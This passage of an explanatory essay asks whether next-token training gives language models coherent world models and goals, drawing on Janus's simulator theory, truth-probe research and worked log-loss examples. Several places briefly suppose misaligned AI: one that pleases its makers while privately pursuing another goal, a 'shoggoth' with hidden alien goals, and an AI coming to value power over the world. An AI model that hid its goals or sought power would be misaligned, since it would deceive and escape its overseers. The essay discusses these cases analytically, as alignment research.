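Item 21 therefore supports the thesis about beliefs more than the thesis about goals. It gives a reason for a system to end up with one picture of the world, but it concludes only that training doesn't determine which goals the system acquires. That conclusion is compatible with a system having one set of goals, several or none.

Critics have replied that designers choose what training penalises. One imagined training in which half of all examples tested whether a model does the right thing, so that a wrong preference would be penalised as heavily as a false belief. A defender of Yudkowsky's view answered that such training would penalise behaviour without changing the preference behind it. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi, and believed that pleasing its makers would help, would score as well as one that shared their aims. The defender added that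 goals don't support each other as skills do. Getting better at some Atari games helps with others, but having half of human values doesn't make a system any more likely to acquire the rest. The critic disagreed, arguing that feedback becomes more fine-grained as learning goes on. A system that has learned never to lie will be penalised for refusing to lie to Nazis, and will learn the exception.

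This dispute is about training that scores conduct, whereas log loss scores only predictions. Some of those predictions are about what people want, so training on log loss corrects false beliefs about people's preferences just as it corrects false beliefs about Canberra. It cannot correct which of those preferences, if any, the system itself has. Yudkowsky has since said that the difference between getting something into a system's predictions and getting it into its preferences is central to his thinking.

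His point about beliefs also needs adjusting for a language model, because the model is corrected only by text. Another item in the MIRI essay is that the best predictor of human raters' answers also predicts their systematic errors. Likewise, the best predictor of text also predicts writers' errors, such as calling Sydney the capital of Australia. An accurate predictor therefore has to learn both the facts and who gets them wrong.

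### Goals as a property of the characters

Janus's essay "Simulators" appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. *Janus' Simulators*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains its background. Earlier writers had imagined advanced AI as an agent pursuing its own goal, a genie carrying out orders, or an oracle answering questions as well as it could. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, was none of these. One user got a poor answer to a question, then a good one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer, because the model was continuing a different kind of text each time.

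Janus compares a model trained to predict text to the laws of physics. Everything a person does obeys those laws, but the laws don't have the person's goals. They apply equally to people with opposite goals and to rocks, which have none. In the same way, the model can continue a speech by a pacifist or by a general. Janus calls the model the simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Goals belong to the characters, which can disappear when the scene changes. A better predictor doesn't necessarily produce characters that are better at getting what they want, since accurately predicting a clumsy thief includes predicting the thief's mistakes.

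The essay gives several reasons why a single utility function would describe the training text badly. People in the text often fail to do what would serve their goals, and different passages record the actions of people with incompatible goals. Many tokens, such as the year in a date, report facts rather than further anyone's goals, so a model has to improve its picture of the world to predict them, whatever goals appear elsewhere in the text. When the next token is uncertain, log loss also rewards spreading probability over the possibilities, whereas an agent maximising utility has no general reason to become more random when it is unsure.

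These points support divided goals more directly than Yudkowsky's do, but the analogy with physics is less clear about beliefs. A student's knowledge of a course, like the student's ambition, belongs to the student and not to the laws of physics. Read strictly, the analogy would therefore assign beliefs to the characters as well as goals, which is close to Andreas's conclusion about corpora written by people who disagree. Janus warns against applying this part of the analogy to language models unchanged, with good reason. The laws of physics can govern a chemistry exam without containing a list of the elements. A language model has to store such facts itself, because it must continue both the good student's answers and the bad student's, and nobody supplies it with the facts separately.

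Prediction may even require more knowledge than the writer had. Yudkowsky gives the example of a text that states the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. The writer began with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. The product comes first in the text, so predicting the primes would mean factorising it, which is far harder. No one expects a language model to succeed with very large primes, but the example shows that predicting a text can take different knowledge from writing it. This weakens the idea that the model simply re-enacts the process that produced the text, and strengthens the case for a world model that belongs to no single character.

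Marks and colleagues develop Janus's picture into the "persona selection model", without claiming that the basic idea is original. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to predict many personas, along with the knowledge and reasoning those predictions require. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, the model needs a way to multiply. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the assistant. They compare the base model to an operating system or simulation engine that runs the characters but has no goals of its own. In the opposing picture, the "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, the underlying model has alien goals and plays characters only to serve them. They consider this view extreme when applied to a model that has had only pre-training.

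They also report a small test that compares a base model with the assistant made from it. The prompt is a user's message that offers two tasks, says a coin flip will decide between them, and stops just before announcing the result. The assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, likes one task, such as working out the odds of a dice roll, and strongly dislikes the other, such as writing a program to help poison a city's water. In that example, the assistant continued with "heads", which selected the dice problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and ran each pair with both coin assignments, for a total of 50 prompts. The assistant consistently favoured the result it would prefer, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

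The base model showed no sign of wishful thinking, which here would mean expecting coins to land the way it preferred. That fits the view that its predictions don't serve a preference about the outcome. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the tasks based on the assistant's preferences, and the base model's could be quite different. Still, almost all human writers would rather see a dice problem solved than a city poisoned. If the base model had absorbed a general scale of better and worse that affected its predictions, the effect would probably have appeared here. The test would not have detected a scale that influenced its predictions of what characters choose but not of how coins land.

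Fiction complicates the idea that only one set of goals shapes the text at a time. In a story with a hero and a villain, the model must track two opposing aims in the same passage. The author decides the ending, whatever either character wants, and an ambitious villain may fail because villains in such stories usually do. The model therefore has to use the context to work out whose goals affect the next sentence as well as what those goals are.

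### Three kinds of holidaymaker and one bridge

Neither essay calculates what log loss would reward, but a small example can show it. Suppose a corpus contains many texts by people choosing holidays, and three kinds of writer are equally common. Swimmers rank the beach first, then the mountains, then the city. Hikers rank the mountains first, then the city, then the beach. Diners rank the city first, then the beach, then the mountains. Every writer always chooses according to their own ranking.

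A model with no information about the writer should give the beach a probability of 2/3 against the mountains, because swimmers and diners both prefer the beach. It should give the mountains 2/3 against the city, because swimmers and hikers prefer the mountains, and the city 2/3 against the beach, because hikers and diners prefer the city. These predictions form a cycle, as Goldstein's did, and they are also the best available, each with an average log loss of 0.64. A model that followed the swimmers' ranking would have to give the city less than 1/2 against the beach. Its average loss on that choice would exceed 0.69, so log loss penalises the model for making its predictions look like one person's preferences.

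The circle disappears as the model learns more about the writer.

| Choices seen so far | Possible writers | Beach over mountains | Mountains over city | City over beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Swimmer, hiker, diner | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Beach over mountains | Swimmer, diner | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Beach over mountains, city over beach | Diner | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A writer who picks the beach over the mountains can't be a hiker. If the same writer then picks the city over the beach, they must be a diner, and the model can predict with certainty that they prefer the city to the mountains. Before seeing any choices, it gave the reverse a higher probability. Over all three choices, a model that uses the earlier ones in this way has a total loss of 1.10 per writer, compared with 1.91 for a model that treats each choice as if it came from a new writer. Training therefore rewards the model for inferring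 which ranking a writer has, and doesn't reward it for settling on one ranking for everybody. Training on a million more texts would only strengthen the model's estimate that each group is a third of the population.

Now suppose the question is whether a flood destroyed a town's bridge in 1921. A diarist complains about the queue for the ferry, a bus timetable includes a long detour, and a letter describes a wedding party crossing the bridge the following spring. These statements have different authors and subjects, but they are all evidence about the same fact. Assume that each one points to the truth 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. A statement that points to destruction is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if the flood did destroy the bridge as if it didn't.

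Five of seven statements point to the bridge's destruction and two to its survival. The two cancel out two of the five, and the remaining three make the odds 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 in favour of destruction, a probability of about 0.985. An eighth statement should also point to destruction with probability 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2, or about 0.79. A model that treated ferries, timetables and weddings as unrelated would give 0.5. Its average loss on the eighth statement would be 0.69, compared with 0.51 for a model that had inferred what happened to the bridge.

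The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the five writers who point to destruction had all copied the same newspaper, they would count as one source, and the odds would be 4 to 1 that the bridge survived. Tracking who copied whom, as well as who is usually right, can therefore improve a model's predictions.

In both examples the model predicts best by inferring a latent variable. What it learns about the bridge from one document improves its predictions in every other document about the town, whereas learning that one writer is a diner improves predictions about that writer and hardly anyone else. Training therefore favors combining evidence about the bridge from the whole corpus while keeping the diner's tastes separate from the hiker's.

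### Shared values and factional beliefs

The arithmetic depends on all the writers having the bridge in common and ranking holidays differently, not on the bridge being a fact and the ranking being a preference. Prediction separates what writers share from what varies between them, and this only partly matches the division between beliefs and goals.

Writers share some values. Nearly all swimmers, hikers and diners would prefer a holiday without food poisoning, and a model that has learned this from some writers can better predict the others, just as it could with the bridge. One utility function could describe the choices that the model's characters make based on these shared values.

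Beliefs can also divide people. Suppose half the writers in a corpus say that a full moon brings rain, and the other half deny it. A model with no context should give each answer a probability of 50%, and one sentence from the writer may be enough to show which side they are on. If we looked only at what the model writes about the moon, its beliefs would seem to be a conditional mixture, just like the holiday preferences.

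The rest of the corpus contains evidence about whether the moon affects rain. People on both sides of that dispute keep diaries that record which days were wet. If the moon has no effect on rain, the model will predict those entries best by ignoring the moon, even in a believer's diary, as long as believers write down the weather they actually see. To predict all the text, the model needs to store both that the moon makes no difference and that certain people think it does. The corpus has no comparable evidence for settling a dispute over holidays. It contains facts about the price of a beach holiday and how many people enjoyed one, but these don't show that the beach is better than the mountains for someone who cares about different things.

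Even this difference has exceptions. Believers might record every drizzle at full moon and overlook it at other times, so that their diaries supported their theory. Other disputed beliefs, such as beliefs about an afterlife, leave few traces in the text apart from the opinions of those who hold them. On such questions, a predictor may have a good idea of what each group would say but no single answer. If there are objective facts about what is worth wanting, they might also leave traces, perhaps in which lives people later regret. The defensible version of the thesis therefore predicts one stored answer only for disputed facts that leave many independent traces, and several rankings only for goals on which writers really differ.

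Rewarding a model for finding the connection also doesn't guarantee that it will. The model that understands the bridge gains 0.18 per related statement, which may be too little to matter if the corpus contains only a few such statements. A limited network might memorise the ferry and the timetable separately. Experiments with mixtures of true and false text test whether real networks form a shared representation of truth. Other experiments look for several moral rankings in a single model.

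### Is an ideal predictor coherent after all?

Some people who share Janus's general outlook deny that a predictor's preferences are divided. They argue that an ideal predictor's preferences are about its own outputs given its inputs, and that these preferences are coherent. The predictor is indifferent to whether a character in the text gains or loses money. In each context it "prefers" the probabilities that match the text. For example, it gives the beach a probability of 2/3 over the mountains when it knows nothing about the writer, and it is certain once it has identified a diner. These outputs don't conflict, because they respond to different inputs. Supporters call this way of making preferences coherent "conditionalization". An agent with circular preferences could use it too, by replacing "I prefer apples to bananas" with "I choose the apple when the options are an apple and a banana",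 and doing the same for the other pairs.

One objection is that this only relabels incoherent preferences as coherent. We can describe any behaviour as maximising utility if we give a value of 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The fruit-eater would then count as coherent even while paying a cent for every swap around the circle. The proposal's supporters accept that a conditionalized agent keeps losing resources in this way, and that agents with coherent preferences about the world would tend to outcompete it.

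The description still tells us something about an ideal predictor. One short rule, to match the probabilities of the text, covers everything the predictor does, whereas the fruit-eater's new utility function just lists her choices. The rule also excludes some behaviour. A model that followed it wouldn't assign a higher probability to one side of a coin because that side led to a pleasant task, or write dull sentences to make later ones easier to predict.

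*Instrumentality makes agents agenty* accepts that a peculiar utility function can represent what a GPT-like model has learned, and that reinforcement learning with a suitable reward could in principle produce the same model. But it calls it misleading to treat the model as an agent with a utility function, because the model lacks instrumentality, which means doing one thing for the sake of a later result. Alexander gives an example in *Janus' Simulators*. A person whose job was to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask what it says. A language model may be able to explain how to make such a call, but it just predicts the next word. In ordinary pre-training it doesn't generate the text it learns from, so it never gets a better score by influencing what comes next.

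A related essay, *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, argues that training leaves less room for unintended goals when it scores every token separately and immediately. By contrast, a chess program rewarded only for winning must find out for itself what to aim for in the forty moves before, and many different aims might work equally well. This argument partly answers Yudkowsky's point about endless possible utility functions, although it can't rule out goals that would change the model's behaviour only in situations that never came up in training.

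The coherence found through conditionalization applies to forecasting. The utility function ranks predictions, but it does not rank the beach against the mountains. A predictor could therefore follow the rule perfectly and still produce characters who share no preferences beyond avoiding food poisoning.

Supporters of conditionalization extend their argument to predictors that are not quite ideal. Suppose training accidentally leaves a model with a slight preference for stories in which the beach wins. Acting on that preference everywhere would conflict with the huge number of conditional habits the model uses to predict hikers and diners. They suggest that the simplest repair would be to drop the preference. If training tends to favour simple solutions, it would move the model further from having goals of its own.

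### Could simplicity unify values?

In *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023), Richard Ngo draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same tendency. He begins with beliefs, where a simpler and broader idea can absorb a collection of earlier ones. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see many kinds of animal behaviour as examples of traits that help animals reproduce. Ngo thinks that values can change in the same way, and defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples of simpler and broader values. In his clearest example, utilitarianism, someone who starts with ordinary feelings about kindness, fairness and honesty may come to see all of them as ways of increasing welfare, and then care mainly about welfare.

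Ngo links this to grokking, in which a neural network that already has a low loss on its training examples can become much better at new examples after further training. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions that generalise, so a general rule eventually replaces memorised answers. Ngo summarises value systematization as "grokking values". An AI that began by valuing curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiled resources might come to value power over the world, which covers all of these. If he is right, a system could start with many separate values and end up with a coherent set, even without pressure from anything like a money pump.

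In Ngo's account, a simpler theory still has to fit the data, whereas a simpler set of values has to preserve enough of the old values for the agent to accept it, a requirement he calls conservatism. People differ in how they balance simplicity against conservatism. Few become thoroughgoing utilitarians, and people rarely try to systematise their taste in food. Ngo expects AIs to be under less pressure towards simplicity than people are, because large networks have more room to store complicated values and more data to learn from. He also describes a process that narrows values instead of broadening them. If an AI valued resources in general but money was the only resource in its later training, it might come to value money instead.

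One commenter on *Value systematization* asked why a mind would make the change at all. The commenter argued that an agent that cares about three things for their own sake gains nothing, judged by those values, from caring about a fourth thing that explains them. It could use the simpler value as a shortcut in planning and still check its plans against the original three. Ngo replied that a collection of values often gives no answer when they conflict. A person may believe that pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley is right, that pushing someone in front of it is wrong, and that using a lever or one's hands makes no moral difference. A simpler principle would resolve the conflict, and Ngo expects capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Another commenter suggested that people can also resolve conflicts by adding exceptions, which may make their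 values more complicated, just as expert chess players' rules become more detailed with experience.

All of this concerns an agent that already has values. Ngo's argument is most plausible for his main examples, systems that learn from reward, where one assistant or agent has to deal with every situation. In a system trained only to predict, the values belong to different people. The hiker's and the diner's preferences don't need to be reconciled, because the two never have to make a decision together inside the model. Log loss also takes the place of conservatism, since it strictly penalizes the model for dropping rankings that writers hold. Storing three rankings instead of one takes very little space, while a model that used one ranking for everybody would incur more than 0.8 extra loss over the three holiday choices for every new writer. Simplicity might still eliminate a ranking that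 one writer in a million holds, but it could eliminate an equally rare belief for the same reason.

In the bridge example, storing one fact is simpler than storing separate notes about ferries, timetables and weddings, and it also predicts the next document better. In the holiday example, a single ranking is simpler but predicts worse. This difference is the best reason to doubt that pressure for simplicity would unify a base model's goals as it unifies its beliefs.

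Both could also favour unity of goals in one case. Suppose the three groups all want the cheapest holiday, and the fares from their home towns make the beach cheapest for swimmers, the mountains for hikers and the city for diners, with their second choices also following the fares. A model that learned this could replace three rankings with one preference for saving money and some facts about fares. It would also predict better, since it could work out what a hiker would do if the fare to the mountains doubled. The groups would differ only in their circumstances, and a single utility function would describe everyone. How far Ngo's idea applies to pre-training therefore depends partly on why people disagree. A good enough predictor should find common goals if most human disagreements about what to do come from different circumstances and beliefs, but it should keep people's goals separate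 if they want different things even when they agree on the facts.

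## How a model trained on true and false text learns to represent truth

If prediction rewards a model for working out what happened to a bridge, the model should contain some trace of that judgement. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found directions in this space that separate true statements from false ones. Another group proposed that these directions arise because models learn to distinguish truthful kinds of writer from untruthful ones. In 2025, researchers built a network small enough to show one way this can happen.

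### Finding a direction for truth

A truth probe is a simple classifier that sorts statements into true and false using only a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built one from plain statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They ran each statement through a LLaMA-2 model and recorded the activations at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtracted the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones, which gave a direction from "false" to "true". The probe classifies a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction.

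A probe that works on one topic might only have learned something about that topic, so it is important to test it on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on the meanings of Spanish words. In the two larger models, the probes were right more than 95% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording of the statements could explain this. A classifier given only the words scored 49%, about the same as guessing, while the probes scored 97%. Transfer was much worse between two closely related topics. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% on "smaller than" statements in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one.

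Probes trained to detect truth can instead pick up other properties, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Marks and Tegmark tested for this with negated statements, where the likely ending is often false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's top prediction for the country is France. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these datasets, so the truth probes must have picked up something more than likelihood. A second test gave less clear evidence. Adding the truth direction to the activations of false statements moved one model 85% of the way towards labelling them as it labelled true ones, but a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, with no factual statements in it, moved the model 70% of the way.

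Negation causes a different problem in the early layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on their negations. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer model, the probe misclassified nearly all of the negations. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Their models were assistants, but Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change from layer to layer in LLaMA-2. A probe may therefore detect a close association between Paris and France in the early layers and something nearer to truth in the middle layers.

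Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labelling any statements as true or false. They used pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and searched for a direction that gave the two answers probabilities adding up to 1, with one of them close to 0. The resulting probe answered questions with 71.2% accuracy on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The method uses coherence to search for beliefs, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet its conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number,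 regardless of which answer is true.

Farquhar and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and the label-free methods often detected which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods detected her opinion. A character's view can be more prominent in the activations than the fact, which makes it harder to use probes on models that are playing a role.

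Labels avoid this problem but leave another. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish "true" from "widely believed".

### Truthful and untruthful writers

Nobody labels text as true or false during pre-training, so a truth direction needs explaining. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that it comes from modelling the people who write the text. Writers who are right about vaccines tend to be right about other things, and may share a formal style. If a model groups them into a truthful persona, it can predict what any of them will say on a new topic.

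They tested this on Alpaca, a post-trained assistant, using questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on the activations for the question alone predicted, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. They then trained the assistant on true answers to some of the questions. On the remaining questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help. The remaining questions concerned unrelated facts, so the training seems to have changed a general tendency in how the assistant answers. Part of that tendency may just be saying "no", which is often the right answer because many of the questions contain a false assumption.

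Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on equations, each labelled with the agent that produced it. Every operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version of the data, some agents mostly used the true meanings of all the operators and others mostly used the false ones. The network extended each agent's habit to an operator that agent had not used in training. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. When tested on new agents with an operator they had not used, the network gave false answers for the most truthful one, because the training agent most similar to it had used that operator's false meaning. Both versions included true answers, but only in the first did an agent's truthfulness on one operator indicate that it would be truthful on the others.

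In these experiments, a token identified the speaker. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked whether a network could learn to represent truth without any label or difference in style. They start from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

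As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues use a collection of articles in which annotators had judged whether each event happened. Of about 71,000 events with a definite label, 2.09% were certainly false. If the false events were scattered at random, both events in a pair would be false 0.044% of the time. In pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

These numbers don't measure false statements, however. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the labels, and its annotators used only the text, without outside knowledge. "Certainly false" therefore means that the article presents the event as not having happened. An accurate report that a ship did not sink and that nobody drowned would contain two such events, while a hoax that presented all its events as real would contain none. Ravfogel and colleagues call the documents news articles,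 but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled them for *MAVEN*, took them from Wikipedia, where few statements are likely to be false. The figures show that events presented as not having happened cluster together in articles. False statements plausibly do too, but the figures are not evidence of it.

### What a truth bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues created artificial data that fits the hypothesis. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer. If the subjects are countries and the answers are cities, a true sequence might be "Canada, Ottawa, Kenya, Nairobi". In a false sequence, both answers are drawn at random, as in "Canada, Lima, Kenya, Oslo". One hidden variable, the truth bit, determines whether the whole sequence is true or false.

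Suppose a network has memorised all the correct answers. Let ρ be the share of true sequences and A the number of possible answers, which we take to be large. If the network could distinguish true sequences from false ones, it would predict the last token of a true sequence with certainty and have no loss. For a false sequence, it could only spread its probability evenly across the possible answers, with a loss of log A. Its average loss would be (1 − ρ) log A.

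A network that ignores the truth bit has to give the correct answer a probability of about ρ and divide the other 1 − ρ among all the answers. On a true sequence, its loss is −log ρ. On a false one, the token that follows had a probability of (1 − ρ)/A, so the loss is log A − log(1 − ρ). Compared with the first network, it loses an extra −log ρ on true sequences and an extra −log(1 − ρ) on false ones. The average extra loss is

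−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ. With logarithms to base 2, losses are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| Share of true sequences | Extra loss on a true sequence | Extra loss on a false sequence | Average gain from tracking truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.80 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
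| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

When 99% of sequences are true, training rewards this representation of truth largely because it helps the network predict the false ones. A network that ignores the truth bit already does well on the true sequences, so about four-fifths of the benefit of tracking the bit (third column) comes from the 1% that are false, where the network should stop expecting the right answer.

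A model trained on real text may gain much less from learning to represent truth. If false statements clustered only as much as the events in the Wikipedia articles, learning that one statement was false would raise the chance that another was false from about 2% to about 4%. On average, knowing whether one statement was true would remove only about 0.0003 bits of uncertainty about the other. A long article provides more evidence than a single statement, and some parts of the internet are surely more consistent in their errors than Wikipedia. Still, it is unusually easy to learn to represent truth from the artificial data, in which one false answer guarantees that the next is drawn at random.

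### Comparing the stored answer with the stated one

The network never receives the truth bit, so it has to infer it by comparing the first answer with what it has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this process in a one-layer transformer, a pared-down version of the standard design for language models. An attention step gathers information from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step then rescales the result to a fixed length. In the simplest version, every subject and answer has its own slots in the activations, so we can read what each token contributes. The table gives every contribution a size of 1, although the sizes vary in a trained network.

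| | Canada slot | Peru slot | Ottawa slot | Lima slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "Canada" | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Contribution of "Ottawa" | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Contribution of "Lima" | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for "Canada, Ottawa" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for "Canada, Lima" | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The token "Canada" brings up its stored answer, Ottawa, and the token "Ottawa" brings up Canada. When the stated answer matches the stored one, all the entries cancel. If the stated answer is "Lima", it brings up Peru instead, and all four entries (Canada, Ottawa, Lima and Peru) remain.

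The network then reaches "Kenya" and must predict the last token. Attention averages over the three tokens, so the leftovers shrink to a third of their size, and "Kenya" adds 1/3 to the slot for Nairobi. The activations also contain 2/3 in Kenya's own slot and a position marker of size 1. After "Canada, Ottawa", the squared length is 1 + 4/9 + 1/9, or about 1.56. After "Canada, Lima", the four leftovers increase it to 2. Normalisation divides every entry by the length, so Nairobi's score is 0.27 after the true pair and 0.24 after the false one.

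The leftovers also make the network's prediction less certain after the false pair. Ottawa's entry never cancelled, so Ottawa also has a score of 0.24, and the two stored answers tie. After the true pair, Nairobi alone has the highest score. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this holds for contributions of any positive size, not only those in the table.

The same process creates a direction that a probe can find. Before normalisation, the position marker is 1 after both true and false pairs. After normalisation, it is 0.80 after a true pair and 0.71 after a false one, so a probe can tell them apart from that number alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones at the first answer. This "truth direction" therefore records whether the text agrees with the network's memory. The memory itself doesn't change when the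 text is false, so "Canada" still retrieves Ottawa.

### Memory first, truth later

The network has to memorise the correct answers before it can check a given answer against them. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of a one-layer network, with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, it memorised the answers within the first 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct second answer with near certainty even when the first was wrong. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the network had seen roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the network became less confident of the correct answer in false sequences.

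The second phase came later when a larger share of the sequences was true, as the small gain at 0.99 would suggest. It still occurred when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were. In the simplified network, where attention always covered all earlier tokens equally, a truth direction formed even when every training sequence was true, so it can arise as a by-product of memorising facts. When attention was trainable, the network learned to ignore the first pair unless false sequences made attending to it useful.

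The pattern also appeared in small transformers with the usual additional components, trained on pairs of English sentences about matters such as where people worked. The sentences in each pair were again both true or both false. Ravfogel and colleagues used one kind of fact at a time, so they did not test whether a network would form one truth direction for jobs, capitals and languages together. The thesis about epistemic coherence needs this kind of unity across topics, and the best evidence for it here is still the transfer between topics that Marks and Tegmark found in large models, which this experiment doesn't explain.

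### Large models after false statements

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. They had it complete sentences about which languages people spoke, each preceded by other sentences that were either all true or all false. The model assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

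Burns and colleagues had tried something similar by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of a prompt. One model's accuracy fell from 80% to 71%, but correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same format for the true and false sentences, which makes their result more convincing. Their result also indirectly supports the co-occurrence hypothesis, since training on text in which falsehoods were scattered at random would not teach a model to become less confident after seeing some. The model could instead have learned a more general tendency to continue whatever pattern it is given.

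A linear probe could separate true sentences from false ones in Llama-3-8B's middle and later layers with over 95% accuracy. Adding the truth direction to the activations in one layer tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Evidently, the model still had the correct answer available, and the false sentences had lowered its probability.

They also examined saved copies of the base model Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. Each test used a sequence of four statements in which the earlier ones were either all true or all false.

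| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe score for the truth of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two phases overlap much more than in the small network, and signs of a truth direction appear well before the model has finished memorising. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because training keeps introducing new facts. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the direction in Pythia, where the direction builds up gradually over many layers. The large models thus share the small network's behaviour, but probably not its exact mechanism.

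### The most frequent answer

In these experiments, "true" means the answer that appears most often with a given subject, because the network learns only from the text and nothing checks that text against the world. If the data had paired Canada with Toronto more often than with Ottawa, the network would have stored Toronto as the answer and treated "Canada, Ottawa" as a sign of an unreliable text.

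The correct answer can be the most frequent one without appearing in most of the texts, because the errors are scattered. Suppose only 20% of sequences were true and there were 512 possible answers. Ottawa would still follow "Canada" about 20% of the time, while each wrong city would follow it less than 0.2% of the time. A network can therefore identify the right answer in a mostly false corpus if the people who are wrong don't agree with each other. But people often share the same misconception. For example, those who get Australia's capital wrong mostly say Sydney. Experiments with consistent falsehoods are needed to find out what a model does in such cases.

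With that restriction, the results support the half of the thesis about world models. A network trained on unreliable text can store one answer, use it to assess the text, and predict a different answer when the text seems false. Its outputs then become less accurate, but the stored answer stays the same. However, the false sequences don't form a competing picture of the world, so training never requires the network to select between two.

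### Applying the same calculation to writers' aims

The derivation of the truth bit also works when the answers are not facts. Suppose the countries are replaced with occasions and the cities with ways of spending them. If 80% of writers are swimmers, who produce sequences such as "summer, beach, weekend, pool", and the rest choose at random from 512 options, knowing whether a writer is a swimmer saves 0.72 bits. This is the same saving as from knowing whether a text was true when 80% of sequences were true. By the same mechanism, a network should store the swimmers' choices and learn a direction that marks departures from them. A probe would find this direction just as easily, although the direction would have nothing to do with truth.

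Suppose the other 20% are hikers, who write "summer, mountains, weekend, forest". A network that treated their choices as noise would spread its probability over 512 options and lose 9 bits on each hiker's second choice, or 1.8 bits per sequence on average. It could avoid almost all of that loss by also storing the hikers' choices and using the first choice to determine which set applies, as in a conditional mixture.

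The arithmetic networks that Joshi and colleagues trained show that this can happen. Their untruthful agents resembled the hikers because they all shared one false meaning for each operator. Just before the network gave an answer, probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Control probes for an unrelated answer never reached 50%. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the agent.

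Neither research group trained a network on people's choices, so the case of the swimmers and hikers is still a prediction. It suggests that a network would learn a cue about a writer's aims much as it learns a cue about truthfulness, and that what it learns depends on how people differ from the majority. If the exceptions are scattered, as with people who prefer illness to health, the network needs one ranking and a way to mark departures from it. If the exceptions form groups with consistent tastes, it needs a ranking for each group.

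## Training on corpora that contradict themselves

In the artificial data that Ravfogel and colleagues used, the false answers were random, so they never formed a rival account of the world. False statements in real text aren't simply random. Sceptics have long doubted that a system trained to imitate all the unreliable and conflicting opinions on the internet could end up with one model of the world. One reply is that a lot of text, such as log files and research papers, reports what happened, so a model has to learn how the world works to predict it. Another is that true answers have an advantage even where half the text is wrong, because they are easier to compress than false ones.

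### Why truth might compress better

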